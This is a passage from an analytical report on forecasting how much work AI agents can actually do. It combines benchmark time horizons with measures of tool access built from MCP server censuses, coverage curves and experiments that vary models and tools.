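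Use is also heavily concentrated. In an analysis of 2,874 servers, O'Reilly (2025) found that the top ten had 45.7% of all GitHub stars and the top tenth had 88.3%. Stars are a weak measure of use, but Stein's download data show a similar pattern. The top tenth of servers accounted for 93% of downloads on NPM (about 130 servers) and 75% on PyPI. Servers published by registered companies had 5% of the tools but 58% of the downloads. An obscure server may still be useful as the only public connection to an unusual system, and Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of capabilities had just one tool. But the total number of servers could double without noticeably affecting most users.

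### Censuses of servers

Even the number of servers depends heavily on what counts as one. In the summer of 2025, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol*, collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces and discarded 52% of them as invalid or of little value. Some contained no code, others were unchanged copies of other projects, and others had not been updated for more than a year. Only 26% of the entries on MCP Market, a large marketplace, passed. Some of the discarded servers may still run, but a raw count of listings can be well above the number of distinct, maintained servers.

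Later censuses found the same problem on a larger scale. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) searched GitHub with 24 terms, removed repeated results, and kept projects that contained code, showed recent activity and had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 saved changes. Sinha's *MCP Registry Census* (2026) covers the official registry, which returns a separate record for every version of a server. One server had 1,175 versions. Counting each version as a server would make 75% of the registry appear to have duplicate descriptions, when the true figure is below 4%. The security company Censys instead scans the internet for running servers. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports the ones that anyone can reach, which excludes servers on users' own computers.

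| What the count includes | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings on 17 marketplaces | 2026 | 368,754 | Tang and colleagues |
| GitHub search results, with repeats | June 2026 | 325,580 | Chidambaram and colleagues |
| Distinct GitHub projects | June 2026 | 148,919 | Chidambaram and colleagues |
| Distinct servers on 17 marketplaces | 2026 | 124,267 | Tang and colleagues |
| Version records in the official registry | August 2026 | 84,241 | Sinha |
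| Substantial GitHub projects | June 2026 | 33,319 | Chidambaram and colleagues |
| Distinct servers in the official registry | August 2026 | 25,423 | Sinha |
| Services open to the internet | April 2026 | 12,520 | Censys |

The largest count is about 30 times the smallest. Each count is reasonable for some purpose, but a forecaster who treated Stein's 19,388 servers for February 2026 and the 124,267 from Tang and colleagues as two points on the same trend line would infer very fast growth, most of which did not happen.

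The shape of the growth also depends on what one counts. Stein's download counts fit an exponential curve fairly well. Chidambaram and colleagues found two waves of substantial new projects. The first peaked at 2,144 a month in April 2025. The monthly number then stayed between 1,190 and 1,800 for the rest of the year, before climbing to 4,026 in March 2026. Because the monthly number was roughly constant for much of 2025, growth in the total was closer to linear than exponential during that time. The monthly number fell after March 2026, at least partly because newer projects had not had time to attract stars or contributors.

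### From a published tool to usable access

There is no standard way to get from these counts to a measure of access, but the available evidence fits a series of five steps. A suitable tool has to exist, it has to work, the agent has to find it, the user has to be free to connect it, and its permissions have to cover the action. For tasks that need one connection, access is then

a = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

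where each s is the share of tasks that pass one step, out of those that passed the step before.

Suppose an accounts department has 100 such tasks (the numbers are invented). Tools exist for 80 of them and work for 60. The agent finds the right tool for 54, the firm allows the connection for 27, and the permissions are wide enough for 18, so access is 18%. If developers published tools for the other 20 tasks and the success rate at each later step stayed the same, access would rise only to 22.5%. If the firm instead approved 90% of connections rather than half, access would rise to about 32% with no new tools.

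A task that needs several connections has to pass all the steps for each one. If there is an 80% chance of having each of the three connections that the invoice requires, and they are independent, the chance of having all three is 51%. They are probably not independent, because the same manager may approve or refuse all three, so the chance could be as high as 80%. Calculating a would therefore require a survey that records which connections occur together, as well as which systems each firm has connected.

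The official registry lists 7,258 servers that users install on their own computers through NPM. Afsar drew 400 of these at random and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 started properly, 150 failed, 53 needed credentials and two were no longer available. The 49% success rate is a low estimate, since some failures may have been temporary and a real user would often have the credentials. If all 53 servers that needed credentials had worked, the rate would have been 62%.

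Users also don't choose servers at random. Afsar got 16 of 24 hand-picked, well-known servers to start. Duplicate servers don't widen the range of tasks, but they make it more likely that at least one server for a given task will work. If each server had an independent 49% chance of working, that likelihood would be 74% with two servers and 97% with five. An agent is therefore very likely to find a working server for sending a Gmail message, but may well not find one for a capability with only one public tool.

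A cumulative count of published tools does not show the access lost when a server disappears or its owner removes a function. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of servers open to the internet, confirmed 464 live servers in one scan and could not find 193 of them three days later. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 51% of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions.

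A long list of tools makes it harder for a model to choose the right one. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna 100 tasks, with an average of 15 tools available for each. The model met at least three quarters of the requirements on 61% of the tasks, and on 54% when 50 irrelevant tools were added. When the tools were arranged by function, so that the model could rule out whole branches, it scored 70% without the extra tools and 66% with them. These estimates are imprecise. Adding only 30 irrelevant tools to the plain list raised the score to 64%, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. Still, adding tools does not help if nobody improves the way agents search them.

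People who look for tools for an agent have a similar problem. Guo and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of projects appeared on four or more of the six marketplaces, so a search of only one marketplace will miss many projects.

Even when a tool exists, an agent can use it only if the user connects it, which an employer may forbid. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive files only if the user turns on a Google Drive tool, gives a browser tool the login details, or gives a code tool the equivalent keys.

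Ready-made connections also arrive later than the first public tool. An independent developer published a Google Calendar server on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar connection to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Stein concludes that public tools can give early warning of wider use. This example suggests that access for people who don't write software trails the number of public tools by months, though one example can't establish a typical delay. Delays inside companies are harder to observe because data on who has approved which connections is mostly private.

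A tool for a service rarely does everything that the service can do. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official servers, most of which pass requests on to an existing API (the interface through which other programs use a service). The servers offered a median of only 19% of the operations that the API allowed. A firm therefore cannot assume that an accounting server will let its agent deduct a deposit just because the accounting software supports it. Many operations are obscure, however, so this does not put 81% of tasks out of reach.

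Some limits on access are deliberate. O'Reilly found that the most popular servers in most categories could both read and change data, but that read-only access was common for databases and finance, probably to protect the data. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually supported the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. An agent may therefore have a tool that matches an occupation, or even a broad task, and still be unable to take the final step.

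### Why coverage follows an S-curve

The share of tasks that tools cover cannot exceed 100%, so coverage must level off even if the number of tools keeps growing exponentially.

A simple model shows the shape. Suppose that a field has K tasks that software could reach, that every tool serves exactly one of them, and that developers choose tasks at random. The chance that a particular task has no tool after developers have published n of them is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−n/K) when K is large. So

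coverage ≈ 1 − exp(−n/K)

With one tool for every ten tasks, coverage is about 10%. Doubling the number of tools repeatedly raises coverage to 18%, 33%, 55%, 80% and 96%. At first, coverage grows almost as fast as the number of tools, because nearly every tool serves a new task. The fourth doubling adds the most, 25 percentage points, while a sixth would add only four because by then almost every new tool is a duplicate. If the number of tools doubles at regular intervals, coverage follows an S-shaped curve over time.

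Real tools are spread much less evenly. Stein's dataset averages more than nine tools per O*NET task, and at that density random placement would leave only one or two of the 18,796 tasks without a tool. In fact, almost 17,000 had none. Many of those tasks lack tools because they involve physical work, but tools were also spread unevenly among the tasks that had them. These tasks averaged 86 tools each, yet almost two thirds had fewer than ten. Developers write more and more tools for popular tasks while unusual ones get few or none, so growth in coverage slows earlier than in the simple model, and coverage takes much longer to approach its ceiling.

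The catalogue by Tang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often a new public tool adds a new capability. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of items in a sample that are the only one of their kind as the chance that the next item will be of a new kind. About 1.5% of the tools in the catalogue were the only one with their capability. So if new tools resemble the existing ones, only about one in 65 would add a capability that the catalogue lacks, and doubling the number of tools would add at most about a quarter to the number of capabilities. The estimate is crude, because errors in grouping the tools affect it directly and developers may turn to new fields once the popular ones are full. But it suggests that the number of tools is now growing much faster than the range of things they can do.

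Fields are also at different points on the curve. Stein found 119,685 tools for IT work and 1,642 for healthcare. Another doubling would probably change little for a programmer, who already has several tools for most common jobs, but could matter a good deal to a clinic's office staff. A single growth rate for access across the economy would hide this difference.

Forecasting when an S-curve will level off is difficult because early data fit many ceilings. Stein fitted a levelling curve to the general-purpose share of downloads and estimated a ceiling of 55%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 100%. The share had already reached 50%, so the interval included nearly every ceiling still possible. That series measures downloads, not coverage, but a forecast of access from a year or two of data would have the same weakness. It is safer to estimate the ceiling on access separately, by asking which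 tasks in the defined set an agent could do with every relevant system connected.

### How general-purpose tools change the count

A browser or a command line can serve many tasks, whereas the simple model assumes that each tool serves only one. With a browser and the right logins, an agent might use the firm's bank, its suppliers' websites and its online ledger, although nobody has written a server for any of them. Adding that one tool may increase coverage by half.

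If a general-purpose tool reaches a share g of the tasks, and the specialised tools are spread at random as before, the formula becomes

coverage ≈ 1 − (1 − g) × exp(−n/K)

A field with four specialised tools for every ten tasks would have 33% coverage. Adding a browser that reaches 60% of the tasks would raise this to 73%. Doubling the number of specialised tools would add 22 percentage points without the browser, but only nine with it. The 60% is a made-up value of g, which nobody seems to have measured for a representative set of tasks. The same increase in the number of specialised tools can therefore increase access by very different amounts, depending on which general-purpose tools agents already have.

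Users value the reach of general-purpose tools, which were 14% of the tools in Stein's dataset but 45% of downloads over the whole period. O'Reilly found that the most popular server was Browser Use, with 61,000 stars, and suggests that people use browser tools partly because many services have no usable API or restrict it tightly. A browser is less efficient than an API, since the agent may have to read several pages to find what one API request would return. So specialised tools can still be worth adding for tasks that a browser already covers, because they may make the work cheaper or more reliable.

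A browser gives an agent a tool for almost anything with a website, so s₁ in the five-step measure jumps close to 100% for those tasks. But the agent still needs a password, many websites try to block automated visitors, and the bank may send a code to the finance manager's phone before every transfer. Access then depends mainly on whether the agent is allowed to log in and what it is allowed to do once it has. Counts of public tools contain almost no information about either.

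General-purpose tools also make access harder to separate from competence. Once the firm has given its agent a browser and a login for a supplier's website, the agent has access to that site. If a confusing menu then makes the agent fail, the failure counts toward p, and so does any later improvement when a better model can use the menu.

Stein expects the count of tools to become less informative about particular sectors as general-purpose tools spread, because the same browser tool may serve a bank, a hospital or a school. As one alternative, Stein suggests tracking "skills", which are published instructions for carrying out a particular workflow with general tools. Skills would show more clearly what people want agents to do, but not whether the agents have the logins to do it. Stein also considers it possible that agents will come to write their own tools as needed, in which case public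 listings may stop growing while access continues to widen.

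## Combining competence and access

A forecast that uses both trends needs a rule for combining them. The rule below follows from elementary probability and is an illustration, not a published standard. Health researchers have long used a very similar rule to estimate how many patients a treatment cures in practice.

### The formula for deployed capability

Take a single task, such as settling an invoice. Either the agent has everything the task needs or it fails. Its chance of completing the task is therefore

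chance of success = chance of access × chance of success given access

which is a × p. The idea that an agent without access always fails is really part of the definition of access. If an agent can settle the invoice without the ledger, then the task did not need the ledger.

For a defined set of tasks, give each task i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. Deployed capability is the weighted sum:

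D = Σ wᵢ · aᵢ · pᵢ

If all tasks are weighted equally, D is the share of tasks that agents could complete. If tasks are weighted by working hours, D is the share of working time those tasks take up. Weighting by pay would give a share of value, but a task's price may be a poor predictor of p. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate.

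Each task needs its own success probability, p, because p depends on the task's length. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours and a slope, b, of 0.4. It would complete 88% of half-hour tasks and 40% of 32-hour tasks, so a firm with equal numbers of each could expect 64% overall. Applying the curve to the average length, about 16 hours, would give only 50%.

Roboticists have used the same kind of product to choose a robot's next action. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a kitchen robot a set of skills, such as picking up a sponge. A language model estimated the chance that each skill was a useful next step, and a second model estimated the chance that the robot could carry it out from its current position. The robot then used the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. Adding the second estimate nearly doubled the robot's performance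 compared with versions without it. Ahn and colleagues also assume that a failed skill contributes nothing, but they use the product to rank actions, not to forecast how many tasks robots can do.

The closest equivalent to D is a health statistic called effective coverage. The review *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* traces it to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization. Tanahashi thought the usual measures of coverage focused too narrowly on access and proposed adding others, including quality of care. In *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management*, Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues (2015) estimated the share of malaria fevers that get cured in 43 African countries. They multiplied the share of fevers for which families seek care by an average cure rate, which depends on where patients go, which drug they get and whether they finish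 the course.

A drug trial is a fixed environment in which every patient gets the drug, much as every agent in METR's test gets the tools it needs. Galactionova and colleagues cite a study in which the leading malaria drugs were 98% effective in theory and about 38% effective in practice. They assumed that each drug worked equally well in every country, yet their estimates of effective coverage ranged from 8% to 72% because the other factors differ so much between countries. D could likewise vary widely between firms that use the same model.

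However, the malaria formula does not separate access from delegation. A family that lives next to a clinic but stays at home counts the same as a family with no clinic. A more recent study, *Effective Coverage of Maternal and Newborn Health Services in Sub-Saharan Africa*, also multiplies the quality of care by the use of services among women who need them. For agents it is better to keep the two apart, because a firm can fix low access by connecting a system, which would do nothing for low delegation. The work that agents actually complete is then

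delegated output = D × u

Delegation probably depends on p, so a forecaster cannot safely hold u constant. The author writing for METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, because failures are costly or hard to spot. A model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of about a minute if b is 0.4, or about eight minutes if b is 0.56, as it is for GPT-5. At such high success rates, the formula is too sensitive to b to be much use in predicting when people will delegate these tasks.

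### Why hours and tool counts do not multiply

The formula multiplies shares, so the result cannot exceed 100%. The published trends are in hours and numbers of tools, not shares, so multiplying them directly would be a mistake. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and the number of public tools in Stein's count doubled about every 2.5 months. Their product would double about every month and a half and grow about 280-fold in a year. But if agents can already complete 12% of a set of tasks, D can grow by a factor of about eight at most.

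Hours have to become success rates first. The log-odds of success rise by b with every doubling of the horizon, so the proportional growth of p is roughly

monthly growth of p ≈ b(1 − p)/d

where d is the doubling time in months. If b is 0.4 and d is 3.6, p grows by about 4.4% a month when it is 60% and by 1.7% a month when it is 85%. The horizon keeps growing by 21% a month throughout.

Even a success rate does not directly measure how much work an agent saves. According to METR's author, a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

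Tool counts likewise have to become shares of tasks, using a coverage curve and the later steps from a published tool to usable access.

### A worked projection

The following illustrative projection covers tasks that each take a person eight hours. The model's time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported. The figures for access are invented.

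The slope is 0.4, which is lower than for most models in METR's 2025 data but fits METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that model's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success, and its figures imply a little over an hour for 80% success.

The horizon is twice the length of the task, so log₂(H/L) is 1 and

p now = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 × 1)) ≈ 60%

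A year contains 3.33 doublings, which raises log₂(H/L) to 4.33:

p in a year = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 × 4.33)) ≈ 85%

By then the horizon is about 161 hours. If access rises from 20% to 40% over the same year, D rises from 12% to 34%.

Because D is a product here, its logarithm is a sum, which makes it possible to split the growth between the two causes:

ln(D₁/D₀) = ln(a₁/a₀) + ln(p₁/p₀)

The total growth of 1.04 is the sum of 0.69 from wider access and 0.35 from the better model, so about two thirds of it comes from access. The gain in percentage points cannot be fully divided between the two. Of the 22 points that D gained, wider access would have added 12 with the old model, and the better model would have added 5 with the old access. The other 5 came from having both.

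If access instead starts at 90% and rises to 95%, D goes from 54% to 81%, and competence accounts for 87% of the growth in log D. The table includes these two cases and two variations on the first.

| Case | p | a | D | Share of growth from access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low access | 60% to 85% | 20% to 40% | 12% to 34% | 66% |
| High access | 60% to 85% | 90% to 95% | 54% to 81% | 13% |
| Low access, horizon doubles every seven months | 60% to 75% | 20% to 40% | 12% to 30% | 76% |
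| Low access, horizon 50 times shorter | 13% to 37% | 20% to 40% | 3% to 15% | 41% |

The last row reflects how much horizons differ between kinds of work. According to METR, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as finding the right button on a screen, than for software. If the eight-hour tasks are mostly visual computer use, the model starts with a horizon of about 19 minutes and succeeds only 13% of the time. Its success rate then has much more room to grow, and competence contributes more than access even though access doubles.

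The slope matters less. Raising b to 0.6 in the first case would reduce the share from access by only one percentage point, from 66% to 65%. METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 too shallow. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon. But for an eight-hour task, the two curves give success rates of 56% and 53%, a small difference for a forecast. The choice of curve would matter more for much shorter tasks.

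The contributions also change from year to year. If access doubled again in the second year, to 80%, p would reach 96% and D would reach 76%, and competence would supply only about 14% of the growth. In the third year, neither p nor access could grow much, because neither can exceed 100%. D therefore cannot keep growing exponentially, even if the horizon keeps doubling on schedule.

### Errors in level and errors in growth

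A test that supplies every necessary tool sets a to 100%, so its result is p. Dividing that by a × p gives the error in level:

test result / D = 1/a

In the projection's first case, the test overstates deployed capability by a factor of five at the start of the year and 2.5 at the end.

The error in growth depends on the change in access:

growth factor of D = growth factor of the test result × a₁/a₀

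The test result grows by a factor of 1.42, from 60% to 85%, while D grows by a factor of 2.84. So when access is rising, a test that supplies every tool overstates the level of deployed capability and understates its growth. When access is constant, the test still overstates the level but measures growth correctly. If firms cut back what their agents may do, perhaps after a security scare, the test overstates both level and growth.

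On a logarithmic chart, D starts well below the test result and climbs more steeply towards it. Two forecasts based on the same accurate benchmark can therefore both be wrong about D. Extrapolating today's D at the test's growth rate gives 17% for next year, half the true figure, while treating the test result as D gives 85%, two and a half times the true figure.

This result concerns proportional growth. In percentage points, the test result rises by 25 and D by only 22. The gap between them, (1 − a) × p, widens slightly, from 48 points to 51, because the model can now do more tasks that it still cannot access. Anyone claiming that benchmarks understate growth should therefore specify whether they mean proportional growth or growth in percentage points.

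It also assumes that p in the test equals p at work. If real offices are messier than the test, so that the true p is always, say, 70% of the measured one, the estimate of D is too high but its growth rate is unaffected. But if that percentage falls as models take on longer tasks, the decline offsets some or all of the growth from access. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they leave open the possibility that test results can rise faster than D even where access is widening.

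An error in the level of H also causes an error in the growth of p. For the eight-hour task, an error in H as large as the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would put the current p anywhere between 48% and 71%. Over the next year, p would grow by 62% from the lower figure and by 28% from the higher one. The last row of the table shows a larger version of the same effect.

A forecaster can rely on similar trends in different fields only to a limited extent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fitted time horizons to nine existing benchmarks. It suggested that even where models could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might grow exponentially to days or weeks within five years. If so, a doubling time from software might apply to finance, but growth in the success rate would still depend on the length of the finance horizon, which the forecaster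 would need measured separately.

### When averages mislead

Computing the sum over tasks requires a and p for every task, and nobody has those values. Multiplying average access by average competence avoids this requirement, but gives the right answer only if the two are uncorrelated across tasks.

Suppose half of a firm's tasks have a = 90% and p = 80%, and the other half have a = 10% and p = 40%. The first group contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and the second 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so D is 38%. The averages are 50% and 60%, which multiply to only 30%. The missing eight points are the covariance, a measure of how far a and p rise and fall together:

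D = average a × average p + covariance of a and p

If the firm had instead opened up the tasks at which the model is worse, with the two values of p swapped, D would be 22%. In this example alone, the same two averages can give values of D that differ by a factor of 1.7, depending on whether the firm opens up the tasks at which the model is better or worse.

The firm's agent has access for 50% of the tasks and succeeds at 76% of those, so it completes 50% × 76% = 38% of all the tasks. The error comes from replacing the 76% with 60%, the success rate on a benchmark that supplied tools for every task. Someone who could observe agents only on tasks they can already access would estimate D correctly but overestimate the gain from connecting them to the rest.

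The covariance is probably positive across the economy, because software work is ahead in both tools and model training. Within a firm it could be positive or negative. A good model can easily pay an approved invoice, but a cautious manager may not allow it. A long report on a competitor may need only a web browser, which the same manager will readily provide, but the model is much more likely to do it badly.

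The gain from wider access therefore depends on the model's competence at the newly connected tasks. In the example, raising access in the second group from 10% to 50% would lift average access to 70%. The product of the averages would rise by 12 points, but D would rise by only 8 because the model succeeds at only 40% of the tasks in that group.

A change in the mix of tasks can also look like progress. If the first group grew from half of the firm's tasks to 60%, D would rise from 38% to 45% with the same model and tools. The weights should stay fixed for the whole forecast, and it is better to report the effect of any change in the task mix separately.

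### Tasks with several integrations or steps

A single value of a also ignores differences in how many integrations each task needs. If a is the chance of having any one integration, a task that needs three independent integrations, as the invoice might, has access of a³. When a rises from 60% to 80%, a³ rises from 22% to 51%, so its logarithmic growth is three times that of a. Agents' access to work that crosses several systems will therefore stay low for a while and then rise quickly, unless the approvals all come at the same time.

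Each integration may have several parts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate ordinary software, divides deployment into connections to observations, tools and permissions. Longer tasks probably need more of these parts, and models are also worse at longer tasks. This is another reason to expect a and p to fall together as tasks get longer.

In the formula for D, a partly finished task counts as a failure, even if the agent can do everything except send the payment. This is reasonable for measuring what agents can do alone, but a firm whose staff send the payment themselves still saves most of the time the task would take.

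The time saved depends on where the missing step comes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI does runs of neighbouring steps, called chains. A person checks only the output of the last step in a chain, so adding a step makes the chain less likely to succeed but does not add another check.

Suppose settling an invoice takes four steps: finding it, checking it against the order, paying it and recording the payment. An agent that lacks access only for the last step can do the first three without interruption. If it instead lacks access only for the second step, it has to stop after finding the invoice and wait for a person to check it against the order before it can continue. The agent has access for three of the four steps in both cases, but it needs more supervision in the second case.

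Demirer and colleagues found evidence for this pattern in data on how people use Claude, which they matched to occupations and to business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did a smaller share of the steps when the suitable ones were scattered through the sequence. They used a language model to generate the order of steps in each occupation, but the result also appeared in the processes ordered by practitioners. The evidence concerns AI's ability to do the steps, not its access, but the same reasoning should apply to access because a missing permission also interrupts a chain of steps.

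In their model, delegation might also jump, because a firm may keep organising work the same way through several small improvements in AI, then reorganise it once a longer chain becomes reliable enough to be worth using. D could rise smoothly while delegated output stays flat for a year and then suddenly doubles.

### Bottlenecks and substitution

One alternative to the product is to take whichever factor is smaller:

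D = min(a, p)

The bottleneck rule, which economists call a Leontief function, uses the smaller of competence and access, so improving the larger factor adds nothing. In the projection with low access, the result rises from 20% to 40%, all because of access. With high access, it rises from 60% to 85%, all because of competence. Multiplying the two factors identifies the same one as more important in each case, but attributes some of the growth to the other.

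As an estimate of a share of tasks, the bottleneck rule assumes the greatest possible overlap. If an agent has access for 20% of tasks and the model is competent at 60%, D can be 20% only if the model can do every accessible task. The product assumes that the overlap is what chance would produce. Without any information about the overlap, all that probability theory guarantees is

max(0, a + p − 1) ≤ D ≤ min(a, p)

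For the projection with low access, D lies between 0% and 20% at the start and between 25% and 40% a year later. These ranges are wide, but given the assumed trends in a and p, D grows by at least five percentage points, whatever the overlap between competence and access.

Economists often use a more flexible rule, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Applied to a and p, it would be

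D = (θ·aʳ + (1 − θ)·pʳ)^(1/r), with σ = 1/(1 − r)

Here θ is the weight on access, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one factor can make up for a lack of the other. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economic model of how data make machines more productive, uses the standard interpretation that the factors are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the function takes the Cobb–Douglas form, here a^θ · p^(1−θ). As σ approaches zero, the function becomes the bottleneck rule.

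The extra flexibility does little to help estimate D. A CES function of this kind is a type of average, so its result always lies between a and p, but an agent cannot complete more tasks than it has access for. With equal weights, a σ of 0.5, access of 20% and competence of 60%, the function gives 30%, which exceeds the limit set by access. If σ is above 1, it gives a positive result when access is zero. Cobb–Douglas comes closest to the product, but with equal weights it gives the square root of a × p, which is 35% in this example, while the product is 12%.

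CES is more useful for estimating how much the completed tasks are worth together. The sum in D treats tasks as perfect substitutes, so completing many of one kind makes up for completing few of another. In the earlier example, agents could complete 72% of one group of tasks and 4% of the other, which averages 38%. If the firm needs both kinds of task to produce anything, and only agents can do them, the equivalent figure is 17% with a σ of 1, about 8% with a σ of 0.5, and 4% if no substitution is possible.

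Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, make a similar criticism of indices that add up how exposed each task in a job is to automation. They argue that when the quality of one task affects the value of the others, such indices overstate how many workers AI will displace, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do, and those tasks become more valuable. D has the same weakness when used to predict output or jobs, although it remains a valid count of the tasks that agents could complete.

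Taking the product also assumes that better models do not gain access more easily than worse ones, but competence can sometimes make up for a missing tool. If the firm's accounting software has no integration, a weak model may be stuck, while a stronger one may open the software in a browser and read the ledger from the screen. By the definitions used here, the stronger model has more access with the same tools, so *a* depends partly on the model. Estimating this effect requires experiments that vary models and tools separately.

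## Experiments that vary models and tools separately

The formula D = a × p implies that wider access raises every model's results in the same proportion. If access to the ledger doubles the share of finance tasks that a weak model completes, it should also double the share for a strong one. Several experiments since 2024 have changed the tools or the scaffold but kept the tasks the same. They suggest that results rise in roughly the same proportion across models only when the agent has no other way to do the task.

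### Grids of models and tool sets

The ideal experiment is a grid, with a row for each model, a column for each set of tools, and the same tasks, scoring and budget in every cell. Suppose a weak model reconciles 20% of a firm's accounts by reading the ledger from the screen and 40% with a ledger tool. A stronger model reconciles 40% from the screen. Its score with the tool then shows how tools and competence combine (all the figures are invented):

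| Strong model's score with the tool | Gain in points | Ratio | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 2.0 | Complements, in the proportion that the product predicts |
| 60% | 20 | 1.5 | The same gain in points as the weak model |
| 45% | 5 | 1.1 | Substitutes |

Tools and competence are complements if the stronger model gains more percentage points from the tool than the weaker one, and substitutes if it gains fewer. The interaction is the difference between the two gains. If success rate is the product of competence and tool access, the tool multiplies both models' success rates by the same factor, but the interaction in percentage points is positive. A finding of "no interaction" is therefore ambiguous unless the scale is stated.

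Interactions are hard to measure because each estimate combines the errors of four success rates. With success rates near 50% and independent results, the standard error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in each cell. That is 10 percentage points with 100 tasks and 5 points with 400. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces the error somewhat, because some differences in task difficulty cancel out.

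A good grid also distinguishes having a tool from using it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, ran agents without the tool, with the tool as an option, and with instructions to use it before every action. Comparing the last two conditions shows whether a small gain comes from a poor tool or from a model that doesn't use a good one. No published grid appears to do all of this with the leading models of late 2026.

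### Tools that replace a slower route

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a grid for MCP tools. It tested agents on 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. Agents worked either with just the screen, mouse and keyboard, or with those plus MCP tools from a set of 158. Installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on the screen but one with a tool. Each agent had a limit of 15 or 50 steps, and the results are averages of three runs.

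| Agent | 15 steps, screen only | 15 steps, with tools | 50 steps, screen only | 50 steps, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4% | 31.3% | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 35.3% | 40.1% | 43.3% |
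| Agent-S2.5, using o3 | 36.7% | 42.1% | 47.1% | 49.5% |

With 15 steps, tools multiplied Gemini's success rate by 2.8 but Claude's by only 1.2. A forecaster who measured the effect on o3 and applied the same ratio to Claude would have predicted a 74% success rate with tools, but the actual rate was 35%.

Most of the variation fits substitution. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were poor at operating the screen in this set-up, and tools let them avoid it. Claude could already do many of the same tasks with the mouse and keyboard. The last row of the table compares o3 in a plain scaffold with o3 in Agent-S2.5, a scaffold that adds a second model for locating items on the screen. With 50 steps, tools added 12.4 points in the plain scaffold but 2.4 points in Agent-S2.5, because the better scaffold already supplied much of what the tools offered.

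Qwen2.5-VL does not fit this pattern, because it was weak at using the screen and still gained little from tools. When allowed 50 steps, it gained less than one point and took an average of 37 steps with tools, compared with 31 without them. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, started from a much higher score and gained 5.3 points. Apparently, a model needs some competence to benefit from a tool, and it benefits less once it can manage without the tool.

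The tools themselves seem to have caused the gains. Reviewers had marked 250 of the tasks as ones a tool would make more efficient. With 15 steps, Gemini's success rate on these rose from 6.3% to 24.9%, while it hardly changed on the other 111. The gains may be smaller in ordinary offices, though, because Jia and colleagues made some of the tools by having o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks. Reviewers then removed tools that were too specific, but the rest probably still suit the tasks better than a typical public server would.

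### Tools that a task cannot do without

In OSWorld-MCP, an agent without tools could still use the screen, so the tools more often changed how it did a task than whether it could do it. The product describes a stricter case, in which an agent cannot do the task without the tool.

An older experiment happens to measure both factors of the product. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. One agent used only a browser, one called the sites' APIs, and a third could do both. All three used GPT-4o, which has long been superseded. Overall success rates were 14.8% with the browser, 29.2% with APIs and 38.9% with both.

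Song and colleagues then examined 100 randomly chosen tasks that the API agent had attempted. Fifty were impossible using the APIs alone, and the agent completed 33 of the other 50, so a was 50%, p was 66% and D was 33%. They also widened access while keeping the model the same. The simulated version of Reddit had only 18 API functions and lacked basic ones such as voting on a post. When they added 13 more, the agent's success rate there doubled, from 9.4% to 18.9%.

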